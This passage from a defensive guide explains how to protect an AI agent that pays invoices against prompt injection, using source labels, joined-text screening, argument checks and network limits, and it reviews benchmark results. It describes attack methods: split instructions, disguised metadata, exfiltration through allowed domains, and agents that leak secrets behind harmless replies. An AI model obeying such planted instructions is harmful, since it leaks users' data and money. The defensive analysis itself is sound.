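The label must also carry over to whatever a model produces from the labelled text. A summary of an outsider's note, or an amount extracted from it, still comes from outside. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of data injections through, and Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming fault that dropped the labels when a model extracted values from a tool's response. A reviewer can test for the same fault by following one labelled value from the e-mail to the proposed payment and checking that it still has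 its label.

Under this rule, labels can only fall, so an agent may soon treat everything in its conversation as outside text. If the operator then forbids every sensitive action based on outside text, the agent stops being useful. CaMeL's strict mode shows how much usefulness such a restriction can remove.

An operator can reduce this drawback by keeping outside text out of prompts that don't need it, as with the note in the supplier record. It can also let code or a person raise a label at a few defined points. Code can label an account number as checked once it finds the number in the register for that supplier. A person can raise the label of a single value after comparing it with an independent source, such as a signed contract. A filter's clean verdict shouldn't raise a label, because it is only an estimate, and neither should a model's opinion that a note looks genuine.

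For older records without labels, such as five years of invoices already in the database, the safest default is to treat every free-text field as outside text and rely on the existing checks for the numbers.

### Screening the text after joining

The marker phrase "blue heron 4417" got past the filter because no check covered the finished prompt. If a workflow must put several pieces of outside text in one prompt, it should screen them together as well as separately.

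1. Decode and clean each piece first, by the procedure for encoded content, so that the filter and the model receive the same characters.
2. Fill in the template, then copy out the parts that contain outside text, in the order in which the model will read them. Include any words that the template places between them. Leave out the operator's standing instructions.
3. Screen the copy as one text, and continue only on a clean verdict.
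4. Send the model exactly the text that passed. If any program shortens, translates or reorders it afterwards, screen it again.
5. Record which pieces went into the text. If the filter flags the whole but none of the parts, the staff member who investigates will need to know where each part came from.

For the accounts department, a staff member can repeat the marker test with this check in place. The log should now contain one entry for the complete phrase, recorded after the template was filled and before the payment model ran.

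An agent joins text repeatedly, because each tool result adds to the conversation and the model rereads all of it before its next action. To cover every combination, the filter would have to score the whole conversation each time it grows. With 20 tool results of 1,000 tokens each, that means screening 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if each result is screened once. The filter can process fewer tokens by screening each new result alone when it arrives and screening all the outside text together before any action that moves money, sends a message or changes a record.

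Lee and colleagues tested instructions split into separate pieces and found that agents could also act on them when the pieces arrived in different tool outputs. A filter that receives all the outside text at least receives the complete instruction. Their study does not show whether the filter would recognise it, because they tested agents and did not test filters on joined text.

Long text can undo the benefit, because a gateway that splits it into chunks may again score the pieces separately. The main tests surrounded the pieces with about 8,000 tokens of other text, or roughly 32,000 characters of English, which is more than three times Azure's limit. Overlapping chunks help with a sentence that falls across a boundary, but not with pieces that are several chunks apart. Operators can remove material that the task doesn't need before screening the text, provided that the model also gets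 the shortened version.

Screening the assembled text works best on instructions that become recognisable once the pieces are joined. It does little against false statements, because their wording looks as harmless after joining as before. It is also unlikely to catch forged metadata, given that one filter flagged none of 108 attempts. The filter can't take into account text stored from an earlier session unless the workflow includes that text in what it submits. Field rules and source labels have to cover these cases.

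### Checking structured replies

A model's replies also pass through structured fields and joined text, and they may expose internal data to people who shouldn't have it. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant. After 130 failed attempts, a request for raw JSON instead of prose produced tool calls with their arguments, internal documents with their metadata, and the output of the assistant's safety classifier. The assistant never revealed its system prompt, which it had been instructed to protect. In the laboratory copy that Quarkslab built to demonstrate the problem, the application passed on whatever the model wrote.

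El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only fix that holds. In practice, the program that sends the reply should build it from a short list of permitted fields:

```
function reply_to_supplier(result):
    return {
        "status": one_of(result.status, PUBLIC_STATUSES),
        "answer": check_text(result.answer)
    }
```

A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because, if a developer later adds a field for the classifier's score, the program leaves it out until somebody decides to publish it.

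The `answer` field needs its own check, because a model can write internal data into the middle of an ordinary sentence. `check_text` could reject JSON in channels meant for prose and search for tool names, internal document numbers and field names that customers never use. This check will miss paraphrases, such as a summary of a staff-only procedure. The operator can prevent those only by withholding the material from the model. A support assistant may need a document's text to answer a question, but it rarely needs the file path or the author's name, and it doesn't need a safety classifier's score.

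All of these checks have to finish before the reply is sent. According to an article on SoylentNews, researchers at Varonis showed that private data could leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot because a safeguard that turned replies into plain text took effect only after the browser had begun to display them. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. An operator that streams replies can hold back each link or image until it is complete, then release it only if its address is on the approved list.

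The right treatment also depends on where the reply will be used. The same string may be harmless in a log, active markup in a web page and a command in a terminal. Eric recommends letting each string do only what its task requires, whatever the model has produced. For the clerk's payment summary, that means displaying the text with all markup disabled and having the web page, not the model, add the invoice link.

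## What should be checked just before an agent acts?

A policy check that runs just before an action examines the action itself, whereas filters, decoding procedures and field rules examine text. The check therefore still works after an injection has gone unnoticed. For example, the supplier-register rule blocks an unregistered account whether the number came from a planted instruction, a forged record or the model's copying error. The check has to run before the action because an agent's final reply is poor evidence of what the agent did.

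### Leaks behind a harmless reply

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent leaked data without showing any sign of it. The agent used a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and automatically loaded any web address the user mentioned. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained a planted instruction, and the agent's input contained a secret, such as the key to an online service. The researchers' server recorded any request that reached it.

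The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless, so a filter on the reply would have passed it. By then, the agent had already sent the data. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the server |
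| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% |
| Tags around outside text | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 0% |

With the list of allowed domains in place, the injection still made the agent try to contact the server in every run, but the network rule blocked each request.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the secret was in the prompt and the system prompt was minimal, so the 88% is weak evidence about current commercial agents. The server's address was also clearly not on the allowed list, but Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can send data through compromised or misused legitimate sites, which a domain list would allow.

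### Why the tool's name isn't enough

The simplest policy check lists the tools an agent may call. It can stop an e-mail summariser from making payments, but it can't stop an attack that changes a value in a call the user asked for.

In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) converted three existing tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests. The tasks involve personal apps, customer service and command-line work. Of the 183 attacks, 104 redirected an action that the task already required, for example by changing a recipient, and 79 added a new action. In the personal-app tests, redirecting an action generally succeeded more often than adding one.

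In one customer-service case, text in a merchant's product listing caused the agent to send a customer's food order to the wrong address. Because the customer had asked for a delivery, a rule permitting the ordering tool would have allowed the call, but a rule that compared the address with the customer's profile would have blocked it.

Checks on arguments can have gaps too. DRIFT, one of the eight defences in the study, writes a plan and a checklist of expected values from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. If a value isn't in the request, for instance because the agent has to find it in a file, the checklist leaves it unchecked. With DRIFT, 22.9% of the personal-app attacks succeeded, compared with 50.0% without a defence. An operator can close this gap by naming a source, such as a register or the user's profile, for each value that isn't known in advance.

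In the command-line tests, the agent had a single tool that could run any command. A list of permitted tools is useless there, because allowing that tool allows every command. Operators can replace a general tool with narrow ones, such as "read this invoice", with arguments that a rule can check.

Wang and colleagues don't count a biller's inflated invoice as an injection, because billers are entitled to set their own amounts. The accounts department would still lose money by paying it, so its rule has to compare the amount with something the biller didn't write.

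### From a proposed call to a payment

The accounts department can put the last check inside the program that makes payments.

1. **Decode and standardise the arguments.** Convert each value to one form before applying any rule, and refuse the call if the conversion fails. For example, "1.240" means one thousand two hundred and forty in German notation but a little over one in English. File paths also have to be resolved before they are checked, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes.

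2. **Look up the values that the agent shouldn't supply.** The payment tool asks the agent for a supplier code, an invoice number, an amount and a currency. It has no slot for an account number. The program reads the account from the supplier register.

3. **Apply the rule to the exact values the tool will use.** The program puts the standardised values in one record, checks that record and passes the same record to the bank connection. If the connection went back to the agent's original text, it might interpret an amount differently from the rule.

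4. **Tie any human approval to those values.** The program shows the clerk the record itself, not the model's description of it. When the clerk approves, the program stores a fingerprint of the record, a short code calculated from all its values. It also stores the clerk's name and an expiry time, and the approval works only once.

5. **Refuse the call if the values change.** Immediately before paying, the program calculates the fingerprint again. Suppose a clerk approves €6,200 for invoice 0388 and the agent then submits €62,000. The fingerprints differ, so the program refuses the payment. It also refuses if somebody has changed the supplier's account in the register since the approval, because the account is part of the record.

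6. **Restrict the network and the credentials.** Only the payment program holds the bank credentials, and only that program can connect to the bank. Otherwise, an agent with a terminal could contact the bank directly and bypass the rule.

The rule should be short enough for the head of accounts to read and correct:

```
Pay an invoice only if all of these are true:

1. The supplier is active in the supplier register.
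2. The account number comes from that supplier's entry in the
   register. Never take it from an e-mail, an attachment or
   the agent.
3. The invoice belongs to that supplier and is unpaid.
4. The amount and currency match the invoice, and the amount
   is no more than what remains on the open order.
5. Today's payments to the supplier, including this one, total
   €5,000 or less, or a clerk has approved this exact payment.

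Otherwise, refuse the payment and log the reason.
```

The fifth condition uses the day's total so that an agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large payment. The program should lock that total while it handles a payment, or two simultaneous payments could each pass when their combined total requires approval.

The rule can't detect an invoice for goods that never arrived if the amount fits the order. The rule also relies on the register, so the agent's credentials should give it read-only access to the register. A request to change a supplier's account should go to a person, who confirms it using contact details already on file.

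### Designs for less predictable tasks

The payment rule works because the department knows where each value should come from. But a request such as "deal with today's e-mail" has no fixed list of values or actions. Several research designs try to protect such tasks by tracking the data behind each action or testing what caused the action.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL divides the work between two models, a pattern that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) describes. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, which is left to a second model that can't call tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a small program from the user's request. The program might search the mailbox, ask the second model for the amount on an e-mailed invoice and propose a payment. Because the program is written before the second model reads the e-mail, text in the e-mail can't add a step to it.

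The e-mail can still supply a false amount, so CaMeL also labels values with their sources and can refuse a tool call that uses a value from the wrong source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why this adds protection beyond a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits e-mail will also permit an e-mail containing stolen data, but a check on each call can consider where the data came from.

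The fixed plan makes CaMeL poor at tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. No attacks on it succeeded in Wang and colleagues' tests, but many runs never reached the planted text, and the researchers had left its rules on tool calls off. This result is therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL resists attacks.

#### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and by who may read it. Once untrusted text enters the planning model's input, everything the model proposes after that counts as untrusted, and a rule can block consequential actions.

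To postpone this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. It can also have a separate model read the text and answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The planning model can read the full text if it needs to, but its later actions are then more tightly restricted.

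*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that cover most practical cases. The first permits an action if the agent decided on it before reading untrusted text, and it can also require the action's arguments to be trusted. The second lets the agent send data only to people who are already allowed to read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dora may read another, only Ben and Cem may receive a summary of both.

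FIDES, with suitable rules, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a public test with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. Costa and colleagues report that, with the rules on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the rules off, its mechanism for hiding text reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

#### AttriGuard

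*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent would still propose a call if the outside text didn't read as an instruction. At each step, it runs the model a second time with the same history but a weakened version of the outside text. Another model writes this version by turning structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports. For instance, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." If an equivalent call appears in the second run, the program carries out the original. Otherwise, it blocks the call and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

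None of four fixed kinds of attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo. Adaptive attacks, which the researchers revised to get past the defence, succeeded in 6.6% of 61 test cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. In every successful case, the attacker's goal looked like a plausible part of the user's task, so the call appeared in both runs.

The accounts clerk wants the agent to take the amount from the invoice, so a payment with a false amount would probably appear in both runs too. AttriGuard could block an unrelated action prompted by the supplier's note, but the payment rule would still have to check the amount.

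#### What the designs cost

The table compares performance on harmless tasks with and without each design. AgentDojo scores are the share of tasks completed. Scores on AppWorld, the personal-app test in *METAPI*, are the share of checks that the agent's work passed.

| Design | Test and model | No defence | With design | Time or tokens | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | 14 times the time | He and colleagues |
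| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 7 times the time | He and colleagues |
| CaMeL | AppWorld, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.5% | 33.7% | 2.3 times the tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| DRIFT | AppWorld, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.5% | 70.5% | 1.8 times the tokens | Wang and colleagues |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 67.4% | 3 times the time | He and colleagues |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 54.3% | 3 times the time | He and colleagues |

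CaMeL's loss is large on both tests. AttriGuard shows no consistent loss, but the AgentDojo comparison covers only 92 tasks, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. He et al. warn that AttriGuard has more chances to block a legitimate call in long tasks. Wang et al. conclude that none of the eight defences they tested combined strong security with strong task performance.

### How Anthropic combines screening and containment

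In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its agent for office work, Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that enforce rules on file and network access. The proxies can also use a small, fast classifier to inspect each tool result before the model reads it. Anthropic prefers to inspect results live because the logs may not help later. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

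The limits on access apply even when the classifier finds nothing. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its working folder, but blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, which can access only the folders the user has selected. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which instead receives a token with limited permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login.

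In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt containing a harmful step, and Claude sent stored credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Screening wasn't enough because the instruction came from the user, so a classifier designed to detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Limiting network access and keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't access them would have prevented the leak.

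Network limits can also be too broad. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so its allowed list included that address. Outside researchers reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on the same service. The proxy didn't block the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was allowed.

Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as allowing every function available there. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token, and rejects those that use an attacker's key. The accounts department should likewise restrict its bank connection to its own login and to payments, not just to the bank's address.

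Isolation also makes monitoring harder for security staff. Companies' monitoring software couldn't see inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators could use Anthropic's event logs to review activity only afterward. Anthropic also reports that standard isolation software held up well, while its own allowlist proxy failed. An operator with limited security staff should therefore use established isolation tools where it can, and focus its review on the code it writes to connect them.

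### Keeping the benefit of automation

If a clerk has to approve every step, the agent saves little work, and the frequent approvals don't provide much security. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Many of those approvals were presumably correct, but a person who almost always clicks "yes" is likely to miss the rare harmful request. Lan and colleagues add that users typically can't tell whether a request described as a connection check is legitimate.

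Fixed limits can reduce the number of approvals. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. In the accounts department, a payment that meets every condition and stays under the daily limit goes through without a clerk's approval. If 90 of 100 invoices qualify, the clerk can spend more time on the other 10.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that published comparisons overstate how much strict rules reduce the number of tasks an agent can finish. In tests, the protected agent usually gets no human help, so a blocked action becomes a failed task. The unprotected agent can take any action without asking, although many real products would ask before a consequential one. A fairer comparison counts how many approvals each agent needs to finish the same work.

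Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It receives the rules in advance, plans its actions to comply with them, and requests a person's approval only when the rules don't already permit an action. It can also ask the person to trust a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it, so an e-mail with ten tasks needs one decision instead of ten. On AgentDojo, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia, and Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

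These counts come from harmless tasks, on the assumption that the person would approve every request. If the e-mail is malicious, one mistaken approval lets all its instructions through. Garby and colleagues warn that systems that track data flow often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and advise reviewers to examine those relaxations most closely. An operator that adopts this kind of approval should show the person the full decoded text, including anything invisible in the original e-mail, and still apply value checks to payments.

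Another option is to give an agent a way to recover after it reads untrusted text. Otherwise, according to *APPA* (2026), a single untrusted document can block the rest of a task. The paper's design retained 64.2% to 91% of task performance. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, though that result covers only the rules and attacks tested.

Strict rules still limit an agent's usefulness most when outside text is meant to determine its next action, such as when a user asks it to complete every task in a shared document. No rule about values can determine which of those tasks the user would have wanted. The operator can let the agent prepare drafts and make changes that are easy to undo, but require approval before it sends a message, deletes a record or spends money.

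## How much protection do added checks give?

An operator can measure the effect of an added check by running the same workflow with and without it. Both versions need the same model, tasks, permissions and existing filters. An attacker gets the same number of attempts at each version and adapts the attacks to each, because attacks developed against the version without the check would make the check look better than it is. The operator then counts how often the attacker succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

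Three studies of added defences come close to this design, but none measures the separate effect of reviewing retry guidance, encoded content or structured fields. Other results cover parts of the comparison. Choi and colleagues tested random field names on agents with no other defence, so their results don't show what the names would add to an existing filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested decoding on requests for forbidden content, not on injections. For malicious error messages, *CARI* reports results for warnings in the system prompt, not for fixed error codes. For now, operators have to estimate the value of these reviews from tests of other checks.

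### Cleaning tool results with a second model

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two "firewalls" in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Each is a language model that sits between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer reads the arguments of each tool call and removes private information that the task doesn't need. The Sanitizer reads each tool result together with the user's request and writes a copy without the suspected instructions, and the agent receives only that copy.

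The table shows results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Added check | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack in this test, so adding the Minimizer couldn't stop any more, and it reduced completed tasks by almost 16 percentage points. In a live workflow, the Minimizer might still prevent a leak that the Sanitizer misses, but this test couldn't measure that benefit.

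It is unclear how much the Sanitizer itself reduces task completion. With the Sanitizer on and no attacks, the agent completed 74.1% of tasks according to the paper's main results but 67.7% according to its appendix, a drop of about 9 or 15 points. The researchers examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the Sanitizer on and attributed only two of the failures to it and the rest to mistakes by the agent.

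On τ-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, the Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 56.1% to zero without reducing the number of tasks completed. The injection detector also reached zero, but the agent then completed only 6.9% of its tasks. An attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, because an agent that does nothing would also score zero.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on four benchmarks in their abstract, but 16.3% of attacks still succeeded on one of them, Agent Security Bench. They explain that some of the attacker's tools perform harmless operations, so the Sanitizer has nothing to flag.

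### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that flaws in the benchmarks distort the results. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent can't pay the bill even if it ignores the attack. In another, the agent has to send somebody a summary, and the scoring program marks the task as failed if that person receives two messages instead of one. After the researchers fixed such faults, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks under one type of attack, up from 60.9%.

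Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen, then counts any call to one of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from about 70% to 9.25%. The Sanitizer had appeared to lower the rate by 52 percentage points on the original version, but no defence could lower it by more than about 9 points on the corrected one.

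The attacks are also weak, because many contain obvious tags or stock phrases that recent models have learned to ignore. In InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, the success rate against undefended GPT-4o fell from 8.3% to 3.8% when the attacks included an added demand for obedience. A defence may therefore be stopping attacks that a newer model would have ignored anyway.

For a harder test, the researchers attacked AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages. They began with the benchmark's own injections. Where those failed, they tried seven templates that disguise the instruction as trustworthy metadata. Where those failed too, a language model that knew about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using the defence's feedback.

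| Defence | Benchmark's own attacks | Added by disguised attacks | Added by adaptive attacks | Total success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor uses a model to detect and delete injections. In its published results on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.47% of the time. Most of its failures here came from the seven templates, so the attacker needed only new wording and didn't have to refine the attack through repeated attempts against the defence.

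Harder attacks raised the success rate against the Sanitizer from 0% to 30%. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 60.6% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent on the Slack tasks, and the harder attacks would presumably have succeeded more often. The Sanitizer therefore probably stopped at least half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is useful but far from perfect security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues developed both the defence and the attack, so a determined outsider might find more ways through.

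*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported adaptive attacks that got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, according to the article *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested*.

### Prompt screening with a tool gate

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) studies a pair of checks similar to those many operators already have. The researchers ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with test e-mail and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. In each of 169 cases, they placed one of five harmful goals in something the agent would read, such as an e-mail, a document or a group message. Without the added checks, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

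The defence combined pattern matching on the text with a gate that could allow a tool call, refuse it or hold it for a person. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0% with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence. Across 123 ordinary tasks, the gate interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls.

The 0% attack success rate assumes that human reviewers would refuse every call the gate held for review. Since Claude Code users approved nearly all permission requests, some of those calls might go through. The researchers also wrote seven of the gate's rules for the resources that their attacks targeted, such as the wallet, and did not revise the attacks afterwards. Zhao and colleagues describe the defence as tailored to the benchmark and do not claim that it offers general protection. Even if the cases were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes in 169 would be compatible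 with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

The main results give one figure for both layers together, so an operator that already has either prompt screening or a tool gate can't tell from them how much adding the other would help. Interruptions were low partly because many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside the seven custom rules. An operator with more sensitive resources would need more rules and should expect more interruptions.

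The results without the defence show how much the benefit depends on what an agent reads.

| Where GPT-5.3-Codex met the injection | Cases | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% |
| Code repository | 4 | 100% |
| Local document | 50 | 34% |
| E-mail | 50 | 20% |
| Public tutorial | 50 | 0% |

The defence would have had no measurable benefit for an agent that read only public tutorials like these, because there were no successful attacks to stop. The group-chat attacks, however, succeeded with all five models. OpenClaw passed messages from group members to the model in the user's role, so the model treated a stranger's message as a request from its owner. Correcting the role in OpenClaw might prevent many of these attacks without another filter.

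### Several defences on the same attacks

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work through a command line. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing software and organising files, and 56 attacks planted in file names, file contents, settings, program output and archives. It records where the agent met each injection, with error messages as a separate category, which makes *INFUSE* the closest of the three studies to a test of retry guidance. However, the defence results combine all locations, so they don't show whether any defence worked better on error messages than on files.

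Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 undefended models. To compare defences, the researchers tested five models on 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 58.2% of these runs.

| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | Blocks results that a classifier calls malicious | 44.0% |
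| Qwen Guard | Does the same with another classifier | 43.8% |
| Rewriting | Restates each result in neutral wording | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends, and adds a short warning | 25.7% |
| Instructional hardening | Tells the model to follow only the user's task, and repeats this after every result | 14.3% |

Both classifiers were built to recognise harmful chat, so a filter trained on injections might do better. An operator still shouldn't assume that a general safety filter covers tool results.

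*INFUSE*'s good result for instructions in the prompt conflicts with *CARI*, where most attacks in error messages still succeeded despite a general warning. *INFUSE* repeated its warning after every tool result, which may have helped, but it also tested different models and attacks. An operator can easily add such a reminder but shouldn't rely on it to protect a payment.

Rewriting text worked much less well in *INFUSE* than the Sanitizer did on AgentDojo. The Sanitizer received the user's request and could use it to identify instructions that didn't belong, whereas the rewriting model received only the text. Each agent's own model did the rewriting, and some of the five models were small. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded slightly more often with rewriting than without it.

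The effect on useful work varied by model. Instructional hardening raised task completion by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers ran some defences on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the models, so small differences between rows in the table may not be meaningful.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested adaptations of the rule-based designs Progent and CaMeL on the same kind of agent. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate under Progent rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Task completion with GPT-4o-mini fell from 54.0% to 17.0% under Progent and to 31.5% under the CaMeL-style version. Both designs had reduced attacks in other studies, where agents used separate tools with named arguments. The agents in *INFUSE* had one tool that ran any command, so each command's purpose had to be inferred from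 its text. The adaptations were also partial, and the researchers don't extend the result to the original systems.

Changing the model had a clearer effect. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injection, cut the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. An operator that can choose its model therefore has reason to compare switching models with adding another check.

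*INFUSE* used fixed attacks, so these figures don't show how well a defence would hold up against an attacker who revised the attacks. GPT-4o-mini classified whether each attack succeeded, and it probably missed some successes. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people judged that the agent had followed the injection.

The software around the model can also change how often attacks succeed. The researchers replayed 456 previously successful attacks in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and the task the same. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, but the drop is large enough that an operator shouldn't apply a published attack success rate to its own workflow.

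### Why catch rates don't multiply

Suppose the accounts department tries 1,000 attacks on its invoice workflow. Its existing checks stop 900, and in the other 100 the attacker achieves the goal. The department then adds a review of decoded attachments that catches 80% of the missed attacks it examines. The review examines only attacks that pass through the decode step, so the overall success rate would fall from 10% to 2% only if all 100 missed attacks passed through that step.

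| | Through the decode step | By other routes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by the existing checks | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Caught by the new review | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Still successful | 6 | 70 | 76 |

The general formula is:

```
remaining = missed × (1 − share through the step × catch rate there)
          = 100 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.80)
          = 76
```

The review removes 24% of the misses, and the attack success rate falls from 10% to 7.6%.

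This calculation needs the review's catch rate on attacks that the existing checks miss. A product's published rate usually covers all attacks in a test, including ones that the operator already stops. Say that 300 of the 1,000 attacks pass through the decode step and the existing checks stop 270 of them. A review that catches 240 of the 300 has an 80% catch rate, but those 240 could include all 30 of the missed attacks or none of them. If they include none, the review adds no protection.

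This range is wide for the two classifiers in *INFUSE*, each of which lowered the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Running both would leave the rate at about 44% if they caught exactly the same attacks, and lower it to about 30% if they caught entirely different ones. Multiplying gives 33%, which would be right only if the two classifiers caught attacks independently of each other. Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss similar attacks, so the true figure may well be closer to 44%.

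A check that uses different information, such as the supplier-register rule, has a better chance of catching what two text filters both miss.

The share of attacks that use each route can also change. Once the department reviews decoded attachments, an attacker who notices may put the text in the e-mail's subject instead, and the 24% benefit will shrink. If the department leaves the decode step unreviewed and attackers learn about it, many more than 30 of the missed attacks may arrive that way. Reviewing that step would then help more than the first test suggested.

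The department also has to count false alarms. Suppose it receives 10,000 legitimate attachments and 10 attacks a month. At the rates above, one attack a month succeeds without the review, and the review prevents about one success every four months. If the review also stops 1% of the legitimate attachments, clerks have to check 100 a month, or about 417 for each attack prevented. At five minutes each, those 417 take about 35 hours. That work is worthwhile if a successful attack usually costs €50,000, but not if the payment rule already limits the loss to a few hundred euros.

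### What repeated attempts change

An outsider who can send one e-mail can usually send another. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses an automated attacker that reads the agent's earlier responses and changes its approach each round. When the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0% to 1%. A test that allows one attempt per case could therefore make those agents look almost completely safe.

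Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 9.5%.

The table shows the same comparison for other Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

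| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The gap for Opus 4.7 may be due to rounding. A rate of "about 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and at least one of 100 independent attempts would then succeed between 4.9% and 13.9% of the time. The reported 5–6% falls inside that range, so it doesn't show that the attempts depended on each other. Rounding can't explain the figures for Opus 4.5, where the reported rate after 100 attempts is 36 percentage points lower than the formula gives.

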